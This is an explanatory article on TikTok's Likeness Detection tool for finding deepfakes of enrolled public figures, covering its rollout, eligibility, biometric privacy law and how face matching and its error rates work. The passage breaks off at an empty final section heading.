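# How TikTok's Likeness Detection Tool finds and handles deepfakes of public figures

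## What did TikTok launch in November 2026?

Likeness Detection is a TikTok tool that searches for AI-generated content showing a particular person's face, so that the person can review the results and report the ones they object to. TikTok searches only for people who have verified their identity and agreed to the search. The company announced a global launch in November 2026, four months after news emerged of a test with some creators in the United States. In Europe, it presented the tool mainly as a way to protect politicians before the 2027 elections. TikTok has described what users of the tool see and do, but it has published very little about the underlying software.

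### Deepfakes, likenesses and the case for searching

A deepfake is a realistic image, sound recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), an AFP story published by CP24, uses the word more loosely for any text, image, video or sound that looks real but comes from AI. That would include an invented street scene with nobody recognisable in it. The narrower sense suits TikTok's tool better, since the tool starts from a real person. TikTok also has a broader category, AI-generated content, which covers anything made or substantially edited with AI, even if it deceives nobody, such as an obviously AI-made clip a mayor posts of herself riding a dinosaur.

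A likeness is a person's recognisable appearance or voice. TikTok used the word in its rules well before the new tool existed. *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, a TikTok page online in 2024, barred AI content with the likeness of anyone under 18, or of an adult private figure who had not given permission. TikTok's disclosures about Likeness Detection concern the face. They do not describe any search for voices, such as a cloned voice playing over a photograph of a parliament building.

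Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken* (2025) describes a 33-year-old creator, Palmer, who found TikTok accounts in which an AI-generated person recited her scripts. A search for her face would presumably have missed the videos, because the face on screen was not hers. She said she reported the copies to TikTok, "but nothing happens". Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporters that impostors usually take the identity of a famous person or influencer, often to sell crypto scams or bogus cancer cures.

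For people that well known, a complaints system can miss fakes, because somebody has to see a fake before anybody can complain. The fake may be on an account the victim has never heard of, in a language the victim does not read. Even in 2024, TikTok did not rely on complaints alone. Its page from that year also lists automated detection, tips from experts and fact-checkers, and searches for clips or keywords connected with AI content TikTok already knew about. Once TikTok had identified a misleading video spreading elsewhere, it tried to catch similar versions automatically. Several of those methods need a known fake or a tip to start from, whereas a search that starts from a face could in principle find a fake that nobody has noticed yet.

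TikTok also has too many AI-generated videos for any politician's press office to check by hand. TikTok (2025) said in November 2025 that it had labelled over 1.3 billion of them. The total had passed 3 billion by July 2026, according to ChannelX (2026), and TikTok put it at more than 5 billion in November 2026. These running totals cover labelled videos of every kind, and most may well be harmless. Better labelling would also raise the totals, so they do not measure how fast people are making such videos.

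TikTok also says it removed more than 99% of rule-breaking AI content before any user reported it. The claim appears in Sina's *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on the company's press release. The figure doesn't show that the new tool is unnecessary, because it can count only content that a person or system eventually found. It leaves out any convincing fake of a minister that went undetected.

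Scanning also can't determine whether the person shown agreed to the video. A candidate's own campaign and a hostile stranger can make nearly identical AI videos of the candidate, and nothing in the footage shows who had permission. So it makes sense for the platform to find the videos and let the person judge them. YouTube built a similar tool earlier. Its vice president Amjad Hanif said in Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) that creators could already ask for the removal of AI fakes, and that the new technology would "scale that protection".

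### From a US test to a London announcement

The public first learned of Likeness Detection on 17 July 2026, when the social media consultant Matt Navarra posted on X that TikTok was testing it with some US creators. The next day, Malik (2026), in *TikTok to Let Creators Detect Fake AI Copies of Them*, reproduced the post and reported that Zachary Kizer, a TikTok US spokesperson, had confirmed to the technology site The Verge that the test was limited to a small group in the US. Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube’s Playbook on Deepfakes* draws on the same comments and on the sign-up screens shown to creators. TikTok did not disclose how many creators were taking part or when others could join.

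Four months later, on Thursday 19 November, TikTok held its third Safety and Innovation Forum in London. About ten European media outlets attended, according to *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative* (Phelippeaux, 2026). Valiant Richey, whose global role at TikTok covers partnerships, elections and market integrity, presented Likeness Detection and a separate file checker that is open to the public.

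At the same event, Francesca Scapolo, TikTok's government relations lead for European elections, called protecting elections one of the company's most critical responsibilities, CP24 reports. She said the likeness tool would help politicians and governments "identify potentially AI-generated content that has been shared potentially without their consent". The tool only flags possible fakes, which a person must then check. AFP's story names Italy, France and Greece among the countries with elections in 2027. It also discloses that TikTok pays AFP and more than a dozen other fact-checking organisations to verify videos in several countries.

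AFP says TikTok announced the global launch on Friday 20 November, while Sina says it announced both tools on the 19th. The dates probably differ because TikTok presented the tools one day and the news story appeared the next.

The sources differ more on the reasons for the tool than on the dates. Sina's account of the press release does not mention elections. It describes the aim as giving TikTok's users more knowledge of AI content and more control over it, and says the tool is for "eligible creators". AFP mentions politicians and accounts with many followers. Both groups may well qualify, but the order of events suggests that TikTok built Likeness Detection for creators first and added the election argument in the autumn, when it had a European audience to address.

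### How global the launch is

In late November, "global" described TikTok's plan for the tool better than its actual availability. AFP's story and the press release, as Sina relays it, both describe a gradual worldwide rollout. Phelippeaux writes that only a handful of creators had the feature at that point and that TikTok would widen access over the coming months.

These accounts are compatible, since a company can open a programme worldwide and admit very few people at first. But none of the three gives the countries covered, the number of people enrolled or a date by which politicians in a particular country could expect to sign up. It is also unclear whether the handful of creators are the American testers from July or a new group. The safest reading is that TikTok made a worldwide announcement about a service that was still very small. A timeline of "the coming months" leaves little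 time before the 2027 elections the tool is meant to help with.

TikTok's corporate structure adds another uncertainty. China-based ByteDance owns TikTok, but a separate company runs the service in the United States. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general, names that company as TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, which replaced TikTok, Inc. as the US platform's provider on 22 January 2026. Kizer, who described the July test, was speaking for the US service, while Richey and Scapolo, who presented the tool in London, hold global and European posts.

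The tool has the same name in both places and the steps look alike, so the two operators probably use the same or similar software. However, Kizer's assurances in July about the handling of face data concerned a US test, and they may not apply to the face data of a member of the Italian parliament. It is also unknown whether a search for an Italian politician's face would cover videos uploaded by Americans, which matters because a fake meant to mislead Italian voters could come from another country.

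### The file checker is a different tool

TikTok launched two separate products at the same time, Likeness Detection and a public file checker called Identify AI-Generated Content, and they are easy to confuse. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) distinguishes between them in its body, but the headline mentions only one tool and the line beneath it describes the file checker. Someone who reads only those two lines could conclude that anyone can now upload a suspicious video of a politician and learn whether it is fake.

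People can upload an image, video or sound file to the checker to learn whether it carries hidden marks left by AI tools from TikTok or its parent company, ByteDance. The checker does not check whose face is in the file. It is free, and *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes TikTok's announcement as saying that people can use it "even if they don't have a TikTok account".

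Suppose somebody makes a fake speech by a French candidate with another company's video generator and posts it on TikTok. The checker would find none of the marks it scans for, and a careless user might conclude that the video is real. Likeness Detection could still bring the video to the candidate's attention if the candidate had enrolled and the system recognised both the face and the use of AI. The checker should recognise an AI-made picture of an empty beach from CapCut, ByteDance's editing app, but Likeness Detection would not flag it because it contains no face to match.

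Anyone can use the checker through TikTok's Transparency Center, but very few people had access to Likeness Detection when TikTok announced it.

### The path of a case

From the US test and the November reports it is possible to put together the route from sign-up to decision. It has five steps.

1. Enroll. The person opts in and proves who they are through an outside verification company, which in the US test meant a live selfie and an identity document.

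2. Match. TikTok searches AI-generated content for the enrolled person's face. In the July test, Net Influencer reported, the system scanned newly uploaded content once verification was complete. If the November version works the same way, a fake already on the platform when its victim enrolls might escape the search; TikTok has not addressed the point.

3. Notify. The enrolled person learns of possible matches. Kitson describes notifications about suspicious videos or accounts, and Phelippeaux a dashboard that lists the content found. The two descriptions fit together easily enough, although how quickly a notice follows an upload is unknown, and in the last days of a campaign that could decide whether the notice is of any use.

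4. Report. The enrolled person looks at each match and decides what to do about it. Some will be harmless, some may show somebody else's face, and some the person may have authorised. For the rest, they can report a single video or a whole account that they believe is impersonating them.

5. Review. The report goes to TikTok's safety staff, who investigate. Reporting a video does not itself remove it: TikTok judges the report against its Community Guidelines, the rules on what people may post, and can decide to leave the video up.

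## Who may enroll, and what happens to their face data?

Only people TikTok deems eligible can take the first of these steps, and reporters who covered the November launch disagree about who they are. The enrollment procedure is clearer from the American test. TikTok has made a few promises about face data, but the reports on them omit how long the company keeps the data and where. Privacy law is fairly easy to satisfy for a politician who signs up, but much harder for everyone else whose face the system has to examine.

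### Politicians, creators or both

Reports differ on who the tool is for. AFP's story on CP24 names politicians and widely followed accounts. Kitson mentions politicians and government officials but no creators, and Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) also presents it as a feature for politicians. *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, lists state figures, politicians and official accounts first, and connects the launch with election campaigns in nine EU countries over the following 12 months. Phelippeaux, however, writes of creators and public figures, and *TikTok mueve ficha contra los deepfakes* (2026), from Spain's Qué!, describes alerts for creators who have been impersonated.

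Counting reports does not settle who may enroll, because some of them probably share an origin. Kitson's article credits another outlet, Business AM, and gives the same upload limits and the same four ByteDance apps for the file checker as Закон і Бізнес does. AFP and Phelippeaux both reported on the London event, and their versions are easy to reconcile. Each names two groups, and the groups overlap, since a politician is a public figure and a creator with many followers fits both descriptions. TikTok most likely accepts both politicians and prominent creators. However, the handful of early users in Phelippeaux's report were all creators, and none of the reports names a politician who has enrolled.

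The reports give no follower threshold, so "a large number" could mean fifty thousand or five million. Politicians may qualify by their office, regardless of follower count, but that leaves many borderline cases, such as a teacher with 900 followers who is running for a regional parliament for the first time. TikTok already has a special category for the accounts of governments, politicians and parties, which it bars from buying advertising. It could reuse that category here, but there is no sign yet of whether it will.

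The reports don't mention a minimum age either. An adults-only rule seems likely, since YouTube restricts its version to people over 18 and a teenager's consent to a face search would raise legal problems.

Enrolling probably requires a TikTok account, because the results appear in a dashboard and AFP refers to eligible accounts. Creators already have one, but some politicians avoid TikTok on security grounds. In 2023, the European Commission and the European Parliament both barred the app from their staff's work devices. Politicians without an account are just as easy to deepfake, but they probably can't enroll.

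It is also unclear whether staff or agents can use the tool on somebody's behalf. They almost certainly can't take the live selfie, but a minister is unlikely to review matches personally every day, and in most offices a press officer would do it. YouTube lets a channel's managers and editors review matches for the person enrolled. If TikTok has no equivalent, offices may end up sharing the minister's password, which is a security risk for people hackers already target.

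### Enrollment in the US test

Creators in the July test first opted in. According to Net Influencer, TikTok warned in its disclosure for the feature that the face data "may constitute biometric data under applicable law". Biometric data is, roughly, information from a person's body that can identify them, such as a fingerprint or face scan.

Then came the live selfie and ID check, which Jumio, an identity verification company, ran for TikTok. Such services generally look for signs of forgery in the document and compare its portrait with the selfie. They also run a "liveness" test, meant to confirm that the camera is filming a living person rather than a photograph or a replayed video. Net Influencer's account does not describe Jumio's check in that much detail.

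Once the creator had passed the identity check, TikTok's system started looking for the creator's face in new uploads. This takes an enormous number of comparisons, whereas Jumio's check took only one, between the creator and the passport photo. The selfie is probably used for both the check and the search. TikTok's disclosure covers face data for verifying identity and for finding matches, and YouTube likewise uses its enrollment video as the reference for its search.

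The November reports don't name the verification company. Kitson calls it a certified third-party service, and Закон і Бізнес calls it an accredited partner of the platform. It may still be Jumio, since TikTok was working with Jumio four months earlier. But TikTok uses other firms for similar work. Incode, a competitor of Jumio, advertises that its ID and selfie checks help TikTok comply with age rules across its markets. TikTok could also use different firms in different countries. For a politician who wants to know which company will handle her passport, the sign-up screen is therefore a more reliable source than the July reports.

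### What TikTok has promised about the data

Kizer, the US spokesperson, promised in July that "TikTok does not retain ID documents" and that the company uses facial information only to match likenesses and to help identify possible unauthorized uses.

The first promise is stronger because it rules out keeping the documents, while the second limits what TikTok may do with the face data but not how long it may keep it. TikTok needs some record of a creator's face for as long as it searches new uploads for that face. Phelippeaux writes that TikTok does not record personal information, as a way of collecting as little data as possible, but this cannot be literally true if the tool keeps searching. She may have been passing on a narrower assurance about identity documents.

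An age check ends once Incode has an answer, whereas a likeness search has no natural end. Incode says that for age checks it redacts the ID and discards the selfie, keeping only what the decision needs.

Kizer's first promise also applies to TikTok, not the verification company. Jumio, or whichever firm has replaced it, receives the document and selfie first and might keep copies for a time to investigate fraud. Whether it does would depend on its contract with TikTok and on the law, and the reports cover neither.

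News reports do not give a retention period for the face data, the procedure for deleting it when somebody leaves, or the country where it is stored. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that collects personal data to tell people how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide. The GDPR also lets people withdraw their consent at any time and ask for erasure. Illinois requires companies to publish a retention policy and to destroy biometric data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. An enrolled person in either place should therefore be able to get an answer about retention.

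The location matters more for politicians than for most users. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU supervision of TikTok's privacy practices, fined the company €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data and TikTok had not shown that the data was protected to EU standards there. TikTok disputes the decision. The decision predates Likeness Detection, but a defence minister would reasonably want to know whether the same staff could access a scan of her face.

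### The faces of people who never enrolled

If an Italian senator has enrolled and somebody uploads an AI-made video of a crowded square, TikTok's software has to examine the faces in the crowd to tell whether the senator is among them. For each face, it presumably computes a face embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face, and compares it with the senator's. Nearly all of these faces show either people who never enrolled or, because the video is AI-made, people who don't exist.

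How many people who haven't enrolled have their faces analysed depends on whether the system filters for AI-generated videos before it looks for faces. If it does, it can skip a genuine recording of a child's birthday party; otherwise, it has to analyse that too. TikTok describes the tool as a search of AI-generated content, which suggests that it filters first. However, Net Influencer also writes that the system scans newly uploaded content, without limiting this to AI videos.

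Even the narrower search includes real people who have not consented to it. For example, a man may have put his former partner's face into an AI video, or someone may have used AI to change the background of street footage that shows real passers-by. TikTok has labelled billions of videos as AI-generated, so there could be a great many such people.

YouTube has publicly addressed the same problem. On its help page for likeness detection, the company says that the technology can identify only enrolled creators, and that it immediately discards the data for faces that do not match one of them. This limit is useful, but in describing it YouTube also acknowledges that it creates the data, however briefly. The reports on TikTok's tool contain no similar commitment, and Kizer's assurances were about the creators who had signed up.

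Immediate deletion separates a tool like this from a face search engine. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built a huge database from photographs it found online so that its customers could look up almost anybody. Likeness Detection needs to store only the faces of people who enroll. If TikTok immediately deletes the embeddings of everyone else's faces, nobody can later use them to find a stranger. If it keeps them, perhaps so that a newly enrolled politician can search older videos, it will have something much closer to Clearview's database.

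### Consent under European law

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", with a short list of exceptions that includes explicit consent. The prohibition covers an ordinary video of a face only once somebody uses technical means, such as a face embedding, to identify the person.

Enrolled people fit the consent exception well. They ask for the search, complete several deliberate steps to get it, and would lose little by refusing, because they could still report fakes in the ordinary way. TikTok has to explain the processing properly and let them withdraw as easily as they joined. The vague word "may" in its American disclosure would look odd in Europe, where a face scan made to recognise somebody is plainly biometric data.

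The passers-by have not consented, and TikTok has no practical way of asking them. Its best argument would be that it isn't trying to identify them, because the software determines only that a face is not the senator's, not whose it is. On this view, the processing lacks the purpose that Article 9 requires.

Europe's privacy regulators have rejected that reasoning in a very similar example. The European Data Protection Board's January 2020 guidelines on video devices describe a hotel whose cameras alert the manager when a VIP walks in. Although the VIPs have all given explicit consent, the Board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest whose face it scans has also consented. Likeness Detection closely resembles this system, with a platform in place of the hotel and politicians in place of the VIPs.

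The guidelines do not bind the courts, and some differences between TikTok and the hotel might help TikTok. The hotel scans everybody who enters, whereas TikTok may scan only AI-generated videos, in which many of the faces are invented. Article 9 also has an exception for substantial public interest, and protecting an election seems like a good candidate. But that exception needs a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards for the people affected, so a company cannot rely on a worthy aim alone. TikTok's position therefore looks sound for the people who enroll but doubtful for everybody else, at least until it explains which exception it relies on.

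In the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, Miriam Kohn uses Clearview and TikTok as case studies and proposes a stricter rule, under which EU law would treat all facial images as specially protected biometric data. This would remove the argument about purpose, since the image itself would be protected. It would also affect nearly every video on TikTok that shows a person, even if nobody ever searched it for a face.

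### Illinois and the $92 million settlement

Illinois has a narrower law with a stronger means of enforcement. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get a person's written release before collecting a scan of their face geometry, and to tell them in writing why and for how long it is doing so. The release can be signed electronically. People can sue without proving any loss and recover $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

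More than 20 lawsuits, the first from May 2020, accused TikTok of collecting and sharing personal and biometric data without consent. All Global News' *TikTok Biometric Data Collection* links the claims to TikTok's face filters and the Illinois act. TikTok denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $92 million. It then updated its US privacy policy to let it collect "faceprints and voiceprints". Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, criticised the change because such data can help others identify and monitor people.

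That history probably explains the careful disclosure in the July test. The filters in the lawsuits allegedly analysed faces without proper permission, but creators who enroll in Likeness Detection see a notice and opt in before the search begins. If the notice also states the purpose and the retention period, TikTok should have a strong legal position regarding enrolled people in Illinois.

An American court has been more lenient than Europe's regulators about how platforms handle the face data of people who have not enrolled. In 2024, a federal appeals court in California decided *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms*, which concerned a man who had never used Facebook but whose friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software turned the faces in such photographs into numbers, compared them with the stored faces of its users and discarded those that matched nobody. The court ruled for Facebook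 because the numbers could not identify the man and so were not biometric data under the Illinois act.

TikTok could make the same argument if it discards unmatched faces as quickly as Facebook did. But the ruling rested on evidence about Facebook's system, and it does not bind Illinois courts. The ruling would also help TikTok less when the software makes a mistake. If a woman in Chicago looks enough like an enrolled senator, her video could appear in the senator's dashboard. The system would then have treated her face as identifying someone and shown the result to a stranger.

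Elsewhere in the United States, protections for biometric data depend on the state. In an analysis of TikTok's privacy policy, ConductAtlas says companies should check for consent procedures specific to biometric data in Illinois, Texas and Washington. It adds that people in states without biometric privacy laws may have fewer enforceable protections.

### Why the checks are so strict

Many public figures will be uncomfortable with enrolling. A politician who fears that others will misuse her face must first give TikTok and an outside company a new scan of it, along with an identity document. If the scan were stolen, she couldn't change her face as she could a password. She may also wonder why TikTok needs a selfie when official portraits of her are all over the internet.

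TikTok needs an identity check because people could otherwise use the tool to monitor or censor others. A stalker could enroll with a photograph of a neighbour and receive a notice whenever she appeared in an AI-generated video. A political opponent could enroll as the candidate and report AI clips that her own campaign had made. A portrait doesn't prove identity, because an impostor can get the same one from the internet. A live selfie and a passport are much harder for an impostor to obtain, so requiring them protects people who have never heard of Likeness Detection as well as those who use it.

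The check must withstand deepfakes, since an impostor could try to pass it with a synthetic video of the victim. Incode says iBeta, a testing laboratory, has certified its liveness test. That kind of certification covers tricks such as holding a mask or a screen up to the camera, but not attacks that feed a fake video directly into the software, which require other defences.

This is a convincing case for checking identities strictly at enrollment. It does not justify keeping face data after someone leaves, or keeping any record of strangers' faces, because neither helps stop an impostor. TikTok could check identities strictly and still publish short deletion periods.

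### Who is left out

Private individuals are the largest group without access. TikTok's written policy protects them well by banning unauthorized AI likenesses, but they may have to find violations themselves. For example, a nurse whose former boyfriend makes fake videos of her has neither a public office nor a large following, so under the eligibility rules that AFP and Kitson describe, she could not ask TikTok to search for them. She would have to find the videos herself or rely on TikTok's general detection systems, which might miss them.

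Teenagers are in a similar position. Under TikTok's rules, a fake of a 16-year-old singer is easier to judge than a fake of a senator, because permission is irrelevant for minors. But if the tool is for adults only, the singer, however many followers she has, cannot use it to find fakes of herself.

Journalists are attractive targets for people who want to make a false story seem credible, and YouTube included them, along with officials and candidates, in the pilot it announced in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. The reports on TikTok's launch do not mention journalists as a group, so a local reporter with a modest following may not qualify. Dead politicians cannot take a live selfie, so the tool cannot cover them unless TikTok makes some arrangement for families. It also does not cover people who qualify but refuse, sometimes for good reasons, to provide their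 biometric data.

The number of faces TikTok must analyse depends mainly on how many videos people upload, so it would be much the same with fifty people enrolled as with fifty million. With only a handful enrolled, almost all the people whose faces are analysed lose some privacy and get no protection in return. Opening the tool to more people would let more of them benefit, but each added face would also increase the chance that the software mistakes one person for another.

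## How does the tool match a face in an uploaded video?

All TikTok has disclosed about this process is that the system scans new uploads and shows possible matches to the enrolled person. It has not published its face recognition model, the score at which it treats two faces as the same person, or its error rates. But nearly all face recognition systems have worked in the same basic way for about a decade, so TikTok's probably does too. Researchers have measured the errors such systems make.

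In *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*, Chen (2026) writes that there are no published accuracy figures for Likeness Detection or the file checker. Auton AI News, which ran the article, is not an authoritative source, but the other launch coverage gives no figures either. Without them, a politician whose dashboard is empty can't tell whether there are no deepfakes of her or the software missed them.

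*Following YouTube, TikTok also began testing its own AI portrait recognition tool* (Claire, 2026) comes closest to a technical description. It reports that, according to US spokesperson Kizer, TikTok uses facial images only to build a "comparison model" for its scans. That sounds like a stored template of the creator's face, which the standard method requires. However, in Net Influencer's quotation, Kizer mentions only "likeness matching", so the extra detail may be Claire's interpretation.

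### Older videos, livestreams, photos and voices

The search may also cover older videos. RouteNote's *TikTok tests AI deepfake detection to help creators protect their likeness* describes a scan of AI-generated content "across the platform", whereas Net Influencer specifies new uploads. Both could be right if TikTok checks new uploads from every account. YouTube does this, searching each video once when it is uploaded.

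TikTok has probably limited the search to new uploads, because searching the archive would mean either analysing billions of old videos again or having kept the face data from the first analysis, which would raise privacy problems. A politician who expects deepfakes during a spring campaign would therefore do well to enroll in the winter.

TikTok has not said whether the tool covers livestreams. Because a livestream is not an ordinary upload, the software would have to check it while it was playing. Face-swapping programs can work live, so someone could impersonate a minister in a livestream and leave no video behind. If the broadcaster later posted a recording, the ordinary search could presumably find it.

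Photographs seem more likely to be included. TikTok's definition of AI-generated content includes images, and a still picture is easier to search than a video because it has only one frame. The tool also flags accounts, but it is unclear whether it checks their profile pictures or only lists accounts that have posted matching videos. The second method could miss an impostor who uses an AI portrait of a mayor as a profile picture and sends private messages but never posts a video.

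TikTok has not described any search for voices. In June 2026, YouTube still searched only for faces, though it planned to add audio.

### From a video to a list of numbers

The standard method starts by selecting a sample of frames, because most frames are nearly identical to their neighbours. A 30-second clip at 30 frames per second has 900 frames, and taking one per second leaves 30. Sampling this way can miss a face that appears for only half a second in a fast montage.

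In each sampled frame, a detector looks for faces and marks a few points on each, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates and resizes the face so that these points fall in roughly the same places in every image. Many research systems produce a face image of 112 by 112 pixels. If the face was only 20 pixels wide in the video, the software has to enlarge it, which doesn't restore any detail.

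Next, a neural network converts the square into a face embedding. FaceNet, which Google researchers published in 2015, used 128 numbers for each face, and many later systems use 512. The individual numbers don't stand for anything as simple as the width of a nose. FaceNet's developers trained the network on photographs in groups of three, two of one person and one of somebody else. They adjusted it until the two embeddings of the same person were closer to each other than to the other person's embedding by at least a fixed margin.

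A network trained on enough people can tell apart faces that were never in its training data, so TikTok wouldn't have to train a new model for every senator who enrolls. It could run the frames of each senator's selfie through the existing network and store the resulting embeddings.

A single selfie gives the tool little to compare a video against. A forger may use ten-year-old footage in which a senator has darker hair and no glasses. YouTube supplements the enrollment video with images of the person's face from videos she has uploaded. TikTok could do the same for creators with hundreds of posts, but a politician who opened her account last month would have few videos to use. TikTok could add her official portraits once the identity check had confirmed her identity.

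### Comparing two faces

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity. If the embeddings are *a* and *b*, each with *n* numbers, the formula is:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top line multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where the length ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means the faces are more alike.

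Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. The senator's embedding is (3, 4, 0), and a video contains two faces, with embeddings (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). All three lists have a length of 5. For the first face, the top line is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. For the second, the top line is 0 + 12 + 0 = 12, so the score is 12/25, or 0.48.

The system then applies a similarity threshold, the score above which it treats two faces as the same person. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first face would match. Scores from different models aren't comparable, because 0.5 may be strong evidence of a match in one model and weak evidence in another. So even if TikTok published its threshold, outsiders could learn little from it without the corresponding error rates.

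These comparisons take little computing. Checking 20 million faces against 1,000 enrolled people takes 20 billion comparisons. With 512 numbers per face, that is about ten trillion multiplications, which a single modern graphics chip can do in seconds. Most of the computing goes into finding the faces and producing their embeddings.

Finally, the software has to combine the evidence from different frames. It can follow a face through a scene, average the embeddings and compare the result with the senator's embedding. This reduces the effect of a blink or a blurred frame. Or it can use the best score from any frame, which helps if the senator faces the camera only briefly, but also gives a stranger 30 chances to look like her instead of one. A compromise is to require several frames to score well. TikTok has not disclosed which rule it uses, and the choice affects the number of errors as much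 as the threshold does.

### Missed faces and false matches

A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the face belongs to somebody else, but it also misses more videos that do show the enrolled person. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given model, TikTok can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

At TikTok's scale, even a tiny rate of false matches can produce many of them. Suppose people upload 10 million videos a day with two faces in each, and 1,000 people have enrolled. These numbers are invented, as are the rates in the table. The system compares every face with every enrolled person, which makes 20 billion comparisons a day.

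| False-match rate per comparison | False matches per day | Per enrolled person per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1 million | 20,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 million | 200 | 0.2 |

Twenty wrong videos a day would be a nuisance for a minister's press office and too many for a creator who works alone. At 0.2 a day, each person would see one wrong video every five days. If two AI fakes of a minister appeared each day and the software caught them all, about 1 match in 11 would be correct at the loosest setting and 10 in 11 at the strictest, though the strictest setting would probably miss some fakes.

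Enrolling more people would increase the total number of false matches, but not the number each person sees, which depends on how many faces the system checks. Filtering for AI-generated videos first would greatly reduce the number of faces to check. If one video in 20 were AI-generated, the 20 daily false matches in the first row would fall to one. But if the filter mistook a fake for a real video, the system would never check the faces in it.

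The table also spreads the errors evenly, which real software would not do. A senator with an unusual face might go months without a false match, while one with a lookalike who posts videos every day might get them daily. Relatives can cause false matches too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, has found that most algorithms cannot tell identical twins apart.

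British police have faced this choice. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold for face searches of the national police database because the software made more mistakes with some ethnic groups. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. Some of the lost results were presumably wrong, but the drop shows how much a threshold can matter.

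TikTok has good reason to choose a fairly low match threshold. A phone that unlocks for the wrong face lets a stranger in, whereas a false match in Likeness Detection wastes a few seconds of the enrolled person's time and doesn't remove anything. It may do some harm to the person whose video is flagged for someone else to review, but a missed fake of a candidate two days before a vote could do much more. TikTok could also list the strongest matches first on the dashboard, so that a busy office could stop reading when the results became implausible.

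### Accuracy on good and bad pictures

Face recognition is now very accurate with good photographs. In NIST's ongoing tests on visa and border photos, the leading algorithms miss fewer than 1% of true matches when set to allow one false match per million comparisons. NEC, a Japanese company that sells face recognition, reported in 2025 that its software had an error rate of 0.07% in NIST's test of searches among 12 million people.

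One false match in a million is the loosest setting in the table, so TikTok might well need a stricter one than the border tests use. TikTok's pictures are also worse than those in the border tests. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited a leading algorithm from NIST's tests in 2020 that had an error rate of 0.1% on good mugshots but 9.3% on pictures taken "in the wild", where people may be looking away or partly in shadow.

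Video can be harder still. In NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation* (2017), the best algorithm identified 94.4% of passengers at a boarding gate. At a sports venue, leading algorithms' results ranged from 36% to 87%, depending on where the camera was. Software has improved a lot since then, and a politician speaking straight into the camera, as in a typical deepfake, is much easier to identify than a face in a stadium crowd. The sports venue results are a better guide for deepfakes that show the politician at the back of a rally.

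Small faces remain difficult for newer systems. AdaFace, which Minchul Kim and colleagues at Michigan State University published in 2022, correctly judges whether two photographs show the same person about 99.8% of the time in a standard test with ordinary web photographs. Its best version put the right person first about 72% of the time on TinyFace, a collection of faces that average 20 by 16 pixels. AdaFace's developers designed it for poor images, so a less specialised system would probably do worse.

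TikTok users also put text, stickers and filters over faces. In 2020, NIST tested something similar by drawing digital masks on photographs of unmasked people. The best algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3% of people without the masks and about 5% with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of the masked photographs. Those algorithms predated the pandemic, and developers have since trained newer ones on masked faces, but a large caption over the mouth still leaves less of the face to compare.

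Compression is another problem, because platforms discard fine detail when they shrink videos to save bandwidth. A clip downloaded from one app, sent through a messaging service and uploaded to TikTok may have lost detail three times. In 2022, Seyma Yucer and colleagues found that ordinary image compression harmed recognition more for some groups than others, with performance dropping by up to about 35% for darker skin tones.

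### Who gets more false matches

The average error rate can hide large differences between groups. NIST's 2019 report on these differences covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. They also tended to produce more false matches for women than for men. The differences varied greatly between developers, and some algorithms developed in China did not make more errors with East Asian faces.

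With the invented numbers above, a tenfold difference would mean that if one enrolled politician had 20 false matches a day, a colleague from another group could have 200. The colleague's office might stop using the dashboard, and the tool would then have failed her even if it had caught every fake.

Recent software still misidentifies some groups more often than others. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system behind the police searches, and the British government released the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, the system returned a wrong person in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 9.9% for women but only 0.4% for men.

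Unbalanced training data is the best-known cause. Ketan Kotwal and Sébastien Marcel's 2025 review of the research also discusses skin tone and image quality, so adding more faces to the training set may not be enough. The mix of people on the platform also matters, because strangers of the same sex, ethnic background and age are more likely to produce a false match. A young woman in politics may therefore have far more potential lookalikes among TikTok's uploaders than a 75-year-old man.

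TikTok could reduce the differences by setting a separate threshold for each enrolled person. Before starting the search, it could compare the person's embedding with those of a large, varied set of strangers and raise the threshold if too many scored highly. This would even out the false matches without sorting anybody by ethnicity, but the tool would miss more fakes of people with higher thresholds. To show whether it has solved the problem, TikTok would have to publish error rates for each group on its own videos, not just a good average.

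### When the face is a fake

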